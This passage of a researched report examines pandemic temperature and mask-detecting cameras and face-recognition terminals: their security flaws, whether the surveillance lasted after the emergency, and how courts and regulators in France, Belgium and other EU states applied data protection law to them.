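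It is unknown how many tablets were passed on with faces still stored on their cards. An earlier Japanese case shows that disposal can go wrong even when the owner pays a specialist. In 2019, hard disks holding documents of the Kanagawa prefectural government turned up for resale because an employee of the firm hired to erase them had taken them. The employee had put more than 3,900 disks and other items up for sale since 2016, according to Jiji Press' *出品の記憶媒体3900個 データ消去会社が謝罪* (2019). The firm had searched employees' bags only irregularly. A small shop selling a tablet through an auction site has no contractor and probably no disposal procedure.

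### Security flaws in entry terminals

Records can also leak while a tablet is still in use at the entrance. In August 2021 South Korea's science ministry and its privacy commission announced inspections of thermal cameras with face recognition. Jo reported in *Inspection of Personal Information Processing Practices for 'Thermal Imaging Cameras'* that the ministry had already checked three major networked models. Some had communication functions that were unrelated to measuring temperature, switched on by default and vulnerable to attack. Officials worried that the devices might store or send out voices as well as faces.

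The ministry advised owners to choose products without network functions or to keep the devices offline. A shop that only wanted temperatures could easily have done this, but many Korean employers had connected their terminals to the internet to record attendance and would have lost that function.

Solid Camera's tablet came with a weak default password of six consecutive digits. The settings page let the owner change it at the first login, but the owner could skip this step. If the owner skipped it, anyone who knew the default and was on the same network, such as a shop's guest Wi-Fi, could have opened the settings.

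The security company Kaspersky later found more serious flaws in terminals of this kind. In June 2024 it reported 24 vulnerabilities in biometric terminals made by ZKTeco, which also made one of the temperature tablets that IPVM tested. An attacker could get through a door by showing the terminal a specially made QR code, and could use other flaws to copy the stored biometric data, which a company cannot replace as it would a stolen badge.

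In July 2025, the Korean privacy commission took measures against 175 operators of networked surveillance cameras with security weaknesses in shared facilities, according to Asia Economy's *Stern Warning Issued Over IP Camera Privacy Concerns in Apartments and Parks*. These were general cameras, not fever terminals, but their weaknesses were similar, which suggests that the advice of 2021 had not become common practice.

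### From fever checks to attendance and identification

Owners could remotely switch fever-screening equipment to other uses. Amazon said it did not use the optional face recognition in its Dahua cameras, but an owner could have turned it on later without replacing the camera. This would have taken only a change of setting and a list of faces, and people walking past would have seen no difference.

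According to Jo, by August 2021 employers in South Korea widely used thermal cameras with face recognition to manage attendance as well as to check temperatures. Hikvision's tablet also did both. Such terminals could already identify people when they were installed for pandemic screening, so their owners did not have to repurpose them.

An employee who enrolled their face in 2020 to avoid touching a shared fingerprint reader consented during an emergency, often with no real alternative. If the terminal still records working hours in 2024, the employer is relying on a face template it obtained for a different reason. American workers have sued over the collection of face scans, and the outcomes depend largely on what the employer told people beforehand.

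Police had a more direct interest in linking mask checks to names. The French systems in Cannes and the Paris Metro only counted mask wearers, but in May 2020 the police chief of the Indian state of Telangana announced that officers would use software on street cameras to enforce the mask rule, which carried a fine of 1,000 rupees. Reuters reported in December 2021 that the South Korean city of Bucheon planned to run face recognition on footage from more than 10,000 street cameras to trace infected people's movements and contacts and check whether they had worn masks.

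Errors in mask detection can do more harm when the system also identifies people. In the earlier example of 10,000 people, the software wrongly flagged 450 mask wearers. An officer on the street would see the mask and let the person go. If the system instead sends the image to face recognition and mails a fine, the software has to identify the person from the upper half of the face, which is harder than matching a bare one. Some of the 450 fines could then go to people who were not there. A reviewer who checked both the mask and the match before a fine was sent would catch most of these mistakes.

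### The ratchet argument

In 1987 the economist Robert Higgs compared the American government to a ratchet because it grew during wars and depressions and afterwards shrank only part of the way. Civil liberties groups made the same argument about pandemic surveillance. In March 2020 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, asked governments and companies to roll back intrusive programmes once they had contained the disease. In April more than 100 organisations, including Amnesty International and Privacy International, called for time limits on any new surveillance powers. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union worried specifically about temperature checks, fearing a world after COVID-19 in which companies and public agencies felt free to collect people's temperatures and other health data whenever they liked.

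An organisation can keep a terminal without acting in bad faith, because keeping it does not require the budget and decision that buying it did. After a year, staff know how to use it and someone in the personnel office has come to like the attendance reports. A manager who removes it has to take responsibility for the next incident it might have prevented. FLIR's chief executive had expected temperature screening to last in the same way.

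The ratchet argument, that emergency surveillance outlasts the emergency, turned out mostly wrong for fever checks. The American airport programme and the boom in camera sales both ended while the pandemic continued. Singapore shut down TraceTogether and its building check-in system in February 2023 and deleted the identifiable data, except for records connected with one murder case. The argument also leaves out the risk from equipment that is removed. The Japanese tablets needed wiping because their owners were getting rid of them, and a tablet that leaves a building with its card inside can expose the people who stood in front of it.

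Some operators kept their systems, at least in part. South Korea's quarantine stations, which still had to check travellers for imported diseases, kept their cameras after SARS. In Japan, the railway company JR East had installed face recognition at stations for the Tokyo Olympics to find people on three lists: those who had served prison terms for serious crimes against the company or its passengers, named suspects, and people behaving suspiciously. In September 2021 it removed the first group, citing a lack of public consent, but kept the other two, according to SoraNews24's *Japanese train operator scraps plan to identify past offenders with facial recognition* (2021).

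These cases suggest that equipment stays in use when it is useful to its owner outside an emergency. Fever screening took up a guard's time, held up the queue and stopped healthy customers, so each quiet month gave the owner a reason to end it. Face recognition at a staff entrance replaces a badge, fills in the timesheet and costs almost nothing to leave on. The ratchet argument is therefore much stronger for identification than for temperature checks, and an expiry date is more useful if it covers the enrolled faces than if it covers only the fever check.

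This evidence is biased, though, because airports and governments announce when they end a programme, and camera makers report falling sales to their investors. An office that switches off the temperature reading but keeps the face recognition doesn't announce it. Regulators could find such cases by inspecting terminals installed in 2020 and 2021 and asking each operator what the device still does, how many faces it stores and when anyone last deleted one.

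## European data protection law and temperature checks

A venue in the European Union can break data protection law by checking temperatures, even if it stores nothing. Whether it does depends on several questions under the GDPR. A judge at France's Conseil d'État considered them in the case of Lisses, the town with a fixed thermal camera in a municipal building and portable ones in its schools. On 26 June 2020 the judge allowed the fixed camera to stay and ordered the town to stop using the portable ones at once.

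The Ligue des droits de l'Homme had sued under an emergency procedure that protects fundamental freedoms, including the right to private life, which covers the protection of personal data. Under this procedure, a judge can intervene only if the case is urgent and the breach is both serious and manifestly illegal. On 22 May the Tribunal administratif de Versailles rejected the Ligue's claim without a public hearing and ordered it to pay the town €1,000. The appeal judge heard both sides on 23 June and ruled three days later, six weeks after the Ligue had filed its claim.

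### The questions in the Lisses case

The GDPR applies to the "processing" of personal data, which includes collecting and using data as well as storing them. The appeal judge therefore looked at what people did with the readings, although Lisses argued that its cameras recorded nothing and identified nobody. An operator collects and uses data if someone acting for it takes a reading and it makes a decision based on that reading. A camera falls outside the rules only if visitors choose to use it, nobody operates it, it gives an instant result to the visitor alone, and the result doesn't affect whether they get in.

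The GDPR covers manual processing only when the data go into a file, so the judge also had to decide whether the cameras worked automatically. In the judge's view, an electronic thermometer that displays a number only measures a quantity, which is not automation. A camera that compares the number with a norm and shows the result as a colour does automate part of the work.

This distinction has awkward results. The GDPR does not apply when a guard reads 38.2 °C on a display, remembers that the limit is 38 °C and sends the visitor home, as long as nobody writes the reading down in a file. It does apply if the display turns red at 38 °C. Many handheld thermometers change colour or beep above a set temperature, so on this reasoning whether the GDPR applies could depend on a device setting, even though the visitor would notice no difference. The best defence of the distinction is that the GDPR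 needs a boundary somewhere, and that automatic comparison allows one employee to check thousands of people a day.

The judge then considered whether the readings concerned identifiable people. The school cameras showed the outline of a body and a colour. The judge thought such an image might be sharp enough to identify someone, but did not have to decide this because the employees already knew whom they were measuring. They had to know because an abnormal reading led to a call to the pupil's parents. When a check works only if the operator knows who the person is, the reading is personal data, even if it identifies nobody on its own.

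The same reasoning applies to an office where people swipe a badge and an airport where they carry a boarding pass. It is less certain to apply when a supermarket guard turns away a stranger without asking for a name. The answer would then probably depend on the image, because a temperature tablet's photo of a face is personal data but a blurred patch of heat may not be.

According to the judge, a temperature is health data if the operator measures it to assess a significant sign of someone's health in relation to a particular disease. Because this depends on the purpose of the measurement, a reading that is wrong by a whole degree is still health data. An inaccurate camera may be harder to defend than an accurate one, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate.

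An operator who has got this far needs two kinds of permission. One is an ordinary legal ground under Article 6 of the GDPR, such as a legal obligation or a task in the public interest. The other is an exception to the ban on processing health data in Article 9. The judge considered three exceptions for the school cameras:

- A law can provide for the processing because of an important public interest, if it also contains safeguards. No legal text governed the cameras in Lisses.
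- Health professionals bound by medical secrecy can process the data as part of a prevention policy that rests on a law. In Lisses, municipal employees held the cameras, and there was no such law.
- Each person can give explicit consent. The town could not show that anyone had validly done so.

The last issue was the impact assessment, the written analysis of risks that Article 35 requires before high-risk processing starts. The duty fell on the town of Lisses as controller, the organisation that decides why and how to process the data. The judge said an assessment was required because the data were sensitive, few organisations had used such devices before, and experts disagreed about whether they did anything for public health. The weak evidence that fever checks find infected people was therefore part of why the town had to assess the risks. Lisses had not carried out an assessment, and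 the judge held that this failure alone would have made the school cameras illegal.

The two kinds of camera compare as follows:

| | Fixed camera, municipal building | Portable cameras, schools |
|---|---|---|
| Who operated it | Nobody | Municipal employees |
| Who received the result | The person measured | The employees |
| Effect of a high reading | None | Adults had to leave work, and parents had to collect pupils |
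| Whether people could avoid it | Yes, by walking around it | No |
| Processing under the GDPR | No | Yes, of health data |
| Exception in Article 9 | Not needed | None applied |
| Impact assessment | Not needed | Required but missing |

The fixed camera was allowed partly because of the town's own choices. The supplier had delivered it without any memory at the town's request. The town had also stepped back from a compulsory check for its employees. The Versailles court found from the minutes of a staff health and safety committee that the town was considering one on 16 April, but by mid-May its memos only recommended the check. The appeal judge found that no document imposed or even suggested it. This fits poorly with the memos, although the judge was describing the situation in late June.

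The judge did not discuss whether colleagues and other visitors could see the result on the wall screen. If a manager had regularly watched the screen and acted on the results, the town would have been collecting and using health data, even with the same equipment.

Operators could not use a camera on these terms to keep feverish people out. A visitor with a fever could see the red square and continue into the building, and the town could not stop them without bringing the camera under the GDPR.

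The Versailles court had treated both kinds of camera as processing health data, because nothing in the equipment ruled out a later use that identified people. But it accepted the checks as voluntary, and for the school cameras it assumed that parents had agreed because nobody had claimed otherwise. The appeal judge defined processing more narrowly and consent much more strictly. The stricter view of consent matters more to visitors than the definition of processing, because it protects people who cannot avoid the check.

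### Why consent at a doorway is rarely free

A venue that relies on consent needs neither a law nor a doctor, but under the GDPR, consent to the processing of health data must be free, explicit and specific. People must be able to withdraw it as easily as they gave it, and the controller must be able to prove that they gave it.

Lisses said it had sent every family a form to accept the health rules for the return to school. The town could not show that it had collected the forms, kept them and checked them before taking each child's temperature, or that families had consented specifically to the cameras and known they could withdraw their consent. The appeal judge also applied the GDPR's special rules on children's consent, although EU legislators wrote those rules for online services.

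According to the Conseil d'État's press release *Caméras thermiques à Lisses* (2020), pupils and staff had to accept a temperature reading to enter school. The judge held that this condition alone ruled out free consent, so better paperwork would not have made the thermal cameras lawful.

Consent to a temperature check is not freely given at most entrances. Article 7 of the GDPR gives great weight to whether a service is conditional on data processing that it does not need, and a supermarket does not need a customer's temperature to sell food. An employee who refuses may lose a day's pay or annoy the person who decides on promotions, and a passenger may lose a flight they have already paid for. In April 2020 Spain's data protection agency rejected consent as a general basis for checks at shops and workplaces because people who refused could not go in. The rule protects people who would rather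 refuse, even though many visitors would have agreed willingly, especially those with a vulnerable relative at home.

Consent could be freely given in a building with a second entrance, where people who declined the check got in just as easily. But people with a fever have the most reason to use it. In the earlier worked example, a guard with a handheld thermometer stopped 15 of 50 infected visitors, 14 of whom had a fever. If half of the feverish visitors took the unchecked entrance, the guard would stop about 8.

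The duty to prove consent causes a further problem, because a check that stores nothing leaves no evidence that anyone agreed to it. The operator might have to keep a list of who consented and when, which would hold more data about visitors than if a guard had simply read a thermometer and let them in.

### The Belgian airport cases

In June 2020, the Belgian airports of Brussels (Zaventem) and Brussels South Charleroi started using thermal cameras to identify passengers with a temperature of 38 °C or more. Charleroi wanted to keep sick travellers out of its departure hall. In September and October 2020, it also scanned passengers arriving from "red zones", areas with many infections, and gave those above the limit information about COVID-19, according to *Temperature checks at Brussels South Charleroi Airport (Belgium)* (2022). The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the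 EU's national regulators, published this summary, which the Belgian authority wrote.

Brussels Airport went further by having an ambulance company, Ambuce Rescue Team, recheck passengers flagged by a camera and give them a questionnaire about coronavirus symptoms and other health matters. Passengers were not supposed to board if the second check confirmed a high temperature. The questionnaires were to be kept for five years, according to the EDPB's *Temperature checks at Brussels Airport (Belgium)* (2022), so a form from June 2020 would have stayed on file until June 2025, more than four years after the checks ended in January 2021. This second stage was the most intrusive part of the programme, and the cameras had presumably flagged some of these passengers by mistake.

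Belgium's regulator, the Autorité de protection des données, learned of the checks from the press. It sent Brussels Airport a list of questions on 17 June 2020, according to the Autorité de protection des données' *Décision quant au fond 48/2022* (2022). Its inspectors opened the Charleroi case on their own initiative on 28 August. It decided both cases on 4 April 2022, more than a year after the last checks. (The EDPB's summaries give the year as 2020, which must be a misprint, because the checks had not yet begun.)

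The main issue was the legal basis. The airports had carried out the checks largely under a protocol adopted by the Belgian mobility ministry. Article 9 allows the processing of health data for reasons of public health or important public interest, but only on the basis of a law. The authority held that such a law must be clear and precise, and that the people affected must be able to foresee how it will apply to them. For an airport passenger, that would mean being able to find out beforehand what the airport may measure, what happens after a high reading and how long the airport will keep the data.

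The protocol did not meet this standard because it was not binding under Belgian law and did not clearly set out the purpose or conditions of the processing. The authority based the standard in part on a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice in a case brought by Privacy International, which concerned the bulk transfer of communications data to intelligence agencies. The authority also found that the controllers at Brussels Airport had not shown that they needed the data to fulfil a legal obligation or a public task.

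Both cases also involved faults that the companies could have corrected themselves. At Brussels Airport, one controller's privacy policy left out the legal basis for the checks, and nobody had carried out an impact assessment for the questionnaires. The authority thought an assessment was necessary because the questionnaires involved large-scale processing of health data. Charleroi had carried out an assessment, but the authority criticised its quality. It also criticised how the airport limited the purposes of its data processing, informed travellers and kept its processing register.

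The authority fined all three companies, and all three fines changed on appeal:

| Company | Fine, April 2022 | After the appeal, December 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Brussels Airport | €200,000 | €50,000 |
| Brussels South Charleroi Airport | €100,000 | €25,000 |
| Ambuce Rescue Team | €20,000 | None |

Even the original fines were far below the GDPR's maximum for processing without a legal basis, which is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the three fines were large for the Belgian authority, making up €320,000 of the €738,900 it imposed in 2022, based on the total in Ruelle (2024), in *Les sanctions*, a legal study of the authority's penalties.

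### What the appeal court decided

The appeals went to the Market Court, a section of the Brussels Court of Appeal, which ruled on 7 December 2022. The EDPB's summary of the Brussels case reports that the court cancelled the ambulance company's fine but omits the airport's. Ruelle gives the figure for the airport's fine and reports that the court found both airports' fines disproportionate.

According to the Autorité de protection des données' own *Rapport annuel 2022*, the court objected on more technical grounds, finding that the authority had not taken enough account of mitigating circumstances when it decided that a fine was necessary. Article 83 of the GDPR lists the circumstances that a regulator must weigh before it fines anyone, such as how serious the breach was, whether it was deliberate, what the company did to limit the harm and how well it cooperated.

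The two explanations are compatible, since a regulator that overlooks mitigating circumstances will tend to set its fines too high. But the authority had partly lost the case, so its summary may understate the court's criticism. Ruelle cites a single judgment, 2022/AR/560 and 564, for both airports. The annual report also lists a French-language judgment from the same day, 2022/AR/556, which is probably Charleroi's, because the decision against that airport was in French.

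The court upheld the findings that both airports had broken the law, including by lacking a valid legal basis. It also held that the authority's litigation chamber, which decides such cases, could find breaches and impose penalties beyond those in the inspectors' report. It declined to rule on statements that members of the authority had made to the press, since the court's powers covered only the chamber's decisions. It said that the party alleging bias by a member of the chamber had to prove it.

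The court annulled the whole decision against the ambulance company, while the annual report mentions upheld breaches only for the two airports. Neither the report nor the EDPB's summary explains why the outcomes differed.

### The reply that the government had asked for the checks

The airports' main reply was that they had followed the government's instructions. Brussels Airport also said it had acted in good faith, according to The Brussels Times' *Sensitive data*.

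The reply is partly persuasive. In June 2020 the ministry wanted the checks, and an airport that refused would have had to explain to passengers and airlines why it was ignoring official advice during a pandemic. The main defect was that the government had issued a protocol where a binding rule was needed, which no airport could correct. Belgian law also made the outcome uneven because, as Ruelle explains, the data protection authority cannot fine public authorities unless they sell goods or services on a market. It could fine the airports but not the ministry that wrote the protocol. It also could not have fined a Belgian town that did what Lisses did, though it could have ordered the town to stop.

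The protocol was not binding, so the airports could have asked for a proper legal basis before they began or chosen a less intrusive check. The authority had also published answers to common questions about temperature checks, which its inspectors cited when they opened the Charleroi case, according to the Autorité de protection des données' *Décision quant au fond 47/2022* (2022). If a ministry's request were a sufficient legal basis, a government could have companies collect health data without putting a rule before parliament or publishing a decree.

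The protocol does not explain everything that went wrong, since nothing in it prevented the companies from writing a complete privacy notice or a proper impact assessment. Upholding the findings of breach while cutting the fines by three-quarters therefore seems fair, because it holds the airports responsible without penalising them in full for the government's mistake. The authority had said in its decision that it took the difficulties of the pandemic into account, but the court evidently thought it should have given them more weight.

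In Lisses, a judge stopped the school cameras while the town was still using them, but the Belgian authority's decisions came too late to change what happened to any passenger. The decisions' main value was therefore in guiding operators in the next emergency, which the authority said was one of its aims.

### Different answers within the EU

The GDPR's text is the same in every member state, but several of its exceptions for health data depend on national law. The same temperature check could therefore be legal in one member state and illegal in another.

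Regulators agreed most about manual temperature readings that were not recorded. Like the EDPS, Belgium's authority held that data protection rules did not cover these readings but did cover automated ones. The French regulator, the CNIL, told employers much the same in May 2020. The Dutch regulator agreed that merely reading a thermometer was outside the GDPR, but counted a gate opening or a light turning green in response as automatic processing. This is close to the reasoning about colour codes in Lisses.

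This shared position means that someone whom a guard turns away after an unrecorded reading has no right under the GDPR to an explanation or a correction, and would have to rely on employment, discrimination or consumer law. A visitor turned away by a temperature tablet has more legal protection. The position also benefits visitors, because the easiest way for a venue to stay outside the GDPR is to keep no record at all.

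Italy's regulator, by contrast, held that a manual temperature reading taken on the spot was processing if the operator linked it to the person's identity. Yet Italy was among the countries most willing to allow the checks. In March 2020, employers and unions signed a safety protocol with the government's support. The protocol let employers take workers' temperatures and refuse entry above 37.5 °C, and government decrees then required businesses to follow it.

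The Italian regulator accepted this basis but limited the records. An employer could not store a worker's temperature, but could note that it had exceeded the limit if the employer had to document why it had refused entry. For customers, even that note was normally unnecessary. Belgium and Italy had both started from a protocol, but only Italy's became binding. The Italian rules were also clearer for the person at the door because they set both the temperature limit and what the employer could record.

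A binding rule settles who has decided on the checks but does not make them more useful, and other regulators paid more attention to usefulness. Spain's agency objected that shops and workplaces were taking temperatures before the health authorities had decided whether the checks were suitable. It also warned that the checks miss some infections and that people turned away in public could be stigmatised. It accepted, however, that an employer's duty to keep the workplace safe could provide a legal basis for checking staff. In September 2020, Germany's federal and state regulators jointly concluded that electronic temperature measurement was generally unsuitable for controlling entry, largely because it missed infections.

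Countries differed most on temperature checks for employees. Italian employers could take employees' temperatures at the entrance under the national protocol. The Dutch regulator told employers that they could not check employees' health even with consent, because employees depended on them for their jobs, and that they should leave such matters to a company doctor. French employers could use a handheld thermometer if they kept no record of the result, but could not use thermal cameras.

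The EU's own institutions follow a separate regulation that closely resembles the GDPR. In guidance from September 2020, the EDPS did not forbid them to use automated checks, but advised them to run the equipment live without recording and to keep it separate from other systems such as video surveillance. It also recommended that a high reading lead to a second measurement and a decision by a person, and that institutions regularly review whether they still needed the checks. The European Parliament could therefore operate an automated system in Brussels, while the regulator responsible for the airport just outside the city found the airport's cameras unlawful.

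The EDPS also expected a legal basis, so the contrast is smaller than it looks. The institutions could rely on their duty to protect staff and a formal decision of their own, whereas an airport company has no power to write rules for the public. The EDPS's safeguards would also have prevented the five-year storage of questionnaires, the worst feature of the Zaventem programme.

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, barely applies to these systems. Its strictest duties are for certain "high-risk" uses of AI, and its list of those uses includes neither temperature measurement nor mask detection. The list does include face recognition that identifies people at a distance, but not terminals that only confirm an employee's claimed identity. A fever camera that uses AI might also count as high-risk if EU law treats it as a medical device needing outside certification. An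 amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The later date applies to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices. Until then, and for most entrance checks afterwards, the GDPR remains the main law governing these systems.

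## French rules on cameras that count masks

France wrote a rule specifically for cameras that count masks, but only after a trial had run without one. The rule lasted a year. Since then, the data protection regulator, the CNIL, has developed a broader position on software that analyses video of public spaces, and the Conseil d'État has taken a strict view of such software.

### The trials in Cannes and at Châtelet

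The French company Datakalab first supplied its mask-counting software to Cannes, for the town's markets and buses. RATP, the public company that runs the Paris metro, followed in May 2020 with a trial at Châtelet–Les Halles, a station that normally handles about 33 million passengers a year, according to Bloomberg's *Paris Tests Face-Mask Recognition Software on Metro Riders* (2020). *La RATP va tester des caméras « intelligentes »* (Leloup, 2020) reported that the trial would last three months. It was to start with six cameras on 11 May, the day masks became compulsory on public transport, and grow to twelve.

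The software analysed the images at the camera and sent out only statistics, every 15 minutes. Staff could follow the share of masked passengers on a dashboard. RATP promised to store nothing and to fine nobody based on the results. It planned to use the station's display screens to tell passengers about the cameras. Datakalab's Xavier Fischer said that even someone who stole a camera would find nothing on it, because the analysis took place in working memory.

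RATP had told the CNIL about the trial. Before finishing its review, the regulator told a trade news site that the planned anonymisation offered some privacy guarantees, but a month later it had concluded that the system broke the rules. The trial stopped on 12 June, about two months early, and on 17 June the CNIL published a general warning about smart and thermal cameras.

Peugeot, Bekhat and colleagues (2020) acknowledge in *Point d'étape sur les activités de la CNIL*, a report to the regulator's commissioners, that the CNIL found some basic problems with mask-detecting cameras only after operators had begun to use them. Under the GDPR, organisations are supposed to check their own compliance before they start. The report treats the episode as a sign that these checks are not enough when the technology is new.

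### Why the CNIL objected

In France, as in Japan, filming a recognisable face counts as collecting personal data, even if the software deletes the image at once. *Le cadre juridique des dispositifs détectant le port du masque* (Ramel and Conerardy, 2021), written by two lawyers in private practice, treats this point as beyond doubt and reports that some suppliers had told transport authorities otherwise. The Conseil d'État had reasoned in a similar way on 18 May 2020, when it ordered the state to stop using drones to monitor health rules in Paris. The drones fell under data protection law simply because they could zoom in far enough to identify people.

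The harder problem was the right to object. Article 21 of the GDPR lets people object to the use of their data, but only when the processing rests on certain legal grounds. Ramel and Conerardy worked through the six available grounds for a local authority that runs a transport network:

- Consent fails because the authority cannot obtain it freely from everyone who walks past.
- No law obliged transport authorities to check masks by camera.
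- Protecting someone's vital interests does not fit a count of masks.
- Passengers' contracts contained no clause about it.
- Public authorities cannot rely on "legitimate interests" when they carry out their public tasks.
- A task in the public interest remains, if the authority can show that the cameras are necessary for it.

People can object to processing that rests on this last ground, so the operator had to give passengers a way to do so. At Châtelet, passengers had to shake their heads at the camera to object. The camera had to film and analyse the face to detect the gesture, so the objection came after much of the processing it was meant to prevent. Passengers also had to know where the cameras were and refuse in public, perhaps several times on one journey.

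Objections could also skew the count. Suppose 900 of 1,000 passengers wear masks and half of the other 100 shake their heads to object. If the software leaves out those 50, it reports that 900 of 950 passengers, or 94.7%, wear masks, when the true share is 90%.

Datakalab and RATP defended the system mainly by saying that it stored no data and was not used to punish anyone. This is a good response to fears of leaks and fines, but it doesn't settle whether the operator may analyse the face of someone who refuses.

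RATP's *Observations relatives à la consultation publique de la CNIL* (2022) responds to the regulator's draft policy for smart cameras. RATP wrote that in a limited trial it could offer passengers a route that avoided the cameras, but that this became very difficult once it extended a system across the network. It also doubted that the government would write a separate rule for every project. It objected most strongly that the draft would let shopping centres analyse customers for marketing while making it hard for a public service to improve journeys.

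The complaint has some merit, but it also shows that the right to object worked only while the cameras were rare. If passengers cannot refuse, someone other than the operator should decide whether the system is worth having.

### The decree of March 2021

The government responded by removing the right to object. Article 23 of the GDPR allows a member state to limit people's data rights for an important public interest, such as public health, if the limit is necessary and proportionate and the measure contains safeguards. The transport ministry drafted a decree on this basis, and the CNIL gave its opinion on 17 December 2020. The final version, Decree 2021-269, was dated 10 March 2021 and published the next day, nine months after the Châtelet trial had stopped.

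Service-Public.fr's *In transportation, respecting the wearing of masks measured by intelligent video*, a page on the government's information site, and Genzwurker-Kastner (2021), in *Transports publics*, an article for a motoring club, together give its main terms:

- Transport operators could measure mask wearing only to produce statistics and to adapt their public information.
- They could use only fixed cameras, in vehicles or in public areas of the transport network.
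- The software had to turn images into anonymous data at once. Operators could not store the images or pass them to anyone else.
- The result could contain only the number of people detected and the percentage wearing masks, and operators could not update it more than once every 20 minutes for a given station or stop.
- Passengers had no right to object, and no right of access, correction, erasure or restriction.
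- The permission ran for one year.

The 20-minute minimum interval helped prevent the results from identifying individuals. Late at night, only one passenger might cross the camera's view in a short interval. A result of "one person, 0% masked" would then describe that passenger, and anyone with access to the ordinary security video could see who it was. A longer interval takes in more people, although on a quiet platform even 20 minutes may not be enough.

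In its *Délibération n° 2020-136 du 17 décembre 2020* (2020), the CNIL accepted the purpose of the cameras as clear and legitimate. The ministry had assured it that operators would play standard announcements where average mask wearing was too low and could later move information staff there, but would not send enforcement officers. The software could not identify anyone, so it involved no biometric data. The CNIL called the removal of the right to object relatively novel, but accepted that protecting health could justify it for a limited time. It noted that the permission would in any case lapse if masks stopped being compulsory on transport.

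The CNIL asked that the draft decree make clear that software would analyse the video automatically, and that it require operators to tell passengers they could not object. Genzwurker-Kastner reports that the final decree met these demands. The CNIL also recommended regular assessments of the cameras' effect on the wider health strategy and asked to see the results.

It still warned that the cameras could accustom people to intrusive technology, a version of the ratchet argument. In *Vidéo intelligente dans les trains, bus et métros* (2021), Winston Maxwell, who teaches digital law at Télécom Paris, argues that each measure can probably pass a proportionality test on its own, but that the combined effect of many such systems is still poorly understood.

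### Whether the cameras were necessary

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, argued that the decree was illegal. French law listed eleven purposes for which public authorities could use video surveillance, and collecting statistics was not among them. According to *The French Government Permits Automated Video Surveillance of Mask Wearing*, the group also argued that people standing at chosen points on the network could count masks instead. It also objected that the government had avoided a debate in parliament by using a decree, according to Privacy International's *France to use CCTV to monitor mask-wearing on public transport*.

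The decree allowed operators to do so little with the results that there is a strong case for counting by hand. If an employee counts 1,000 typical passengers and finds 90% of them masked, the margin of error is about two percentage points. Software that mislabels 5% of masked faces and 10% of bare ones would report 86.5% for the same passengers, 3.5 points too low, and staff would have to label a sample of faces by hand to correct that figure.

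Software has the advantage that it can count at every station all day. That would help an operator adjust its announcements by station and hour, but it matters much less for finding out whether passengers in general follow the rule. Ramel and Conerardy suggested handing out free masks at the entrance as a more direct way to raise mask wearing.

There is no public evidence that any operator counted masks under the decree, and no published mask-wearing rate from it. RATP's note to the CNIL is dated 10 March 2022, as the decree's year was ending, and the projects it used to argue its case dealt with crowding on platforms and trains, abandoned luggage, fights and theft, not masks. Masks stayed compulsory on French public transport until May 2022, about two months after the special rule for counting them expired.

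The decree is hard to judge because no results have been published. Its conditions may have led operators to decide that a percentage every 20 minutes was not worth the trouble, which would have spared passengers a pointless system. If any operator did quietly use one, the regular assessments that the CNIL had recommended were never made public.

### The CNIL's position on "augmented" cameras

The CNIL calls video cameras "augmented" when software automatically analyses their images, for example to detect objects or movements. The term excludes face recognition. In July 2022 the regulator published its general position on the use of these cameras in public places, after the consultation in which RATP took part.

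Much of the CNIL's disagreement with RATP was about what counts as a statistic. French rules allow an operator to set aside the right to object for statistical work if objections would prevent or seriously hamper that work. The CNIL's draft generally required a delay between filming people and using the figures, and gave the example of a shopping centre that adapts its advertising a week later. RATP replied that metro passengers are gone within minutes, so the people who see a crowding display on the next platform are not the people the camera counted.

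The CNIL largely came to agree with RATP on that example. According to its *Synthèse des références juridiques applicables* (2024), a transport operator can treat crowd counting as statistics if the counts are used only to show passengers which carriages are emptier. The results must be anonymous, and the system's purpose must not be to trigger an immediate decision.

The rules are stricter when the cameras are used for purposes other than statistics. If people cannot effectively object, the operator needs at least a regulation that sets aside the right to object and provides safeguards. A public authority can sometimes adopt this regulation itself, within its own powers. Using the cameras for policing, including detecting offences, requires an act of parliament.

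Parliament passed one such act for the 2024 Olympic Games. It allowed police, fire services and the security staff of RATP and the national railway to use augmented cameras at large events that faced particular risks, and on the transport serving them. The software could look for eight things, including abandoned objects, weapons, fires and dangerous crowding, but not missing masks. The law banned face recognition and required a person to check every alert. It set an end date of 31 March 2025, which the CNIL explained only a new law could extend. Earlier that month, the Paris police authority approved the software's use in two RATP stations, according to the Préfecture de Police's *Recueil des actes administratifs spécial n°75-2025-145* (2025).

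Operators have also tried to avoid the problem by collecting less data. From January to April 2024 the CNIL worked with RATP on "time-of-flight" sensors, which send out a signal and measure how long it takes to bounce back. They produce a map of distances in which people appear as shapes, usually without recognisable faces. But CNIL (2025) concluded that these images can still be personal data where ordinary security cameras cover the same place, because the operator could match the two, even if it never does. The sensors would probably be little help with masks, since an image too coarse to show a face is unlikely to show what covers it.

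### The Nice ruling and counting masks again

The town of Nice wanted software to monitor video of the streets outside its schools during opening hours, detect illegally parked vehicles in real time and alert the municipal police. In May 2025 the CNIL issued an opinion that the law did not permit this, and Nice asked the Conseil d'État to annul the opinion.

French law lets public authorities film the street for listed purposes, including the safety of people in places exposed to crime. Nice relied on this permission, but the Conseil d'État dismissed its claim in *Municipality of Nice* (no. 506370, 30 January 2026). The court held that permission to film does not cover systematic analysis of the images by an algorithm unless a text expressly says so, and it found no other provision authorising the analysis. Nice also argued that its software was not "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act, but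 the software would still need authorisation in national law.

The software in Nice looked for vehicles, which seems less intrusive than examining every face on a platform. If parked cars need an express text, masks can hardly need less. On the other hand, the case was about alerts to the police, and the judges did not discuss statistics. An operator could argue that the rules on statistical work are the authorisation that Nice lacked. No court has settled this, so what French law would require for a new mask count depends on its use:

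| Use of the mask count | What an operator would probably need |
|---|---|
| A monthly report on mask wearing | The existing rules on statistics, in the CNIL's view. After the Nice ruling, an express text would be safer if the operator uses existing street or station cameras |
| An announcement that plays as soon as the share falls | A regulation that sets aside the right to object, like the 2021 decree |
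| An alert to police, or a fine | An act of parliament |

The 2021 decree has expired, and it never covered shops or offices. A temperature tablet that keeps a shop's door shut until it detects a mask acts immediately on an individual, so its owner could not call it a statistical tool.

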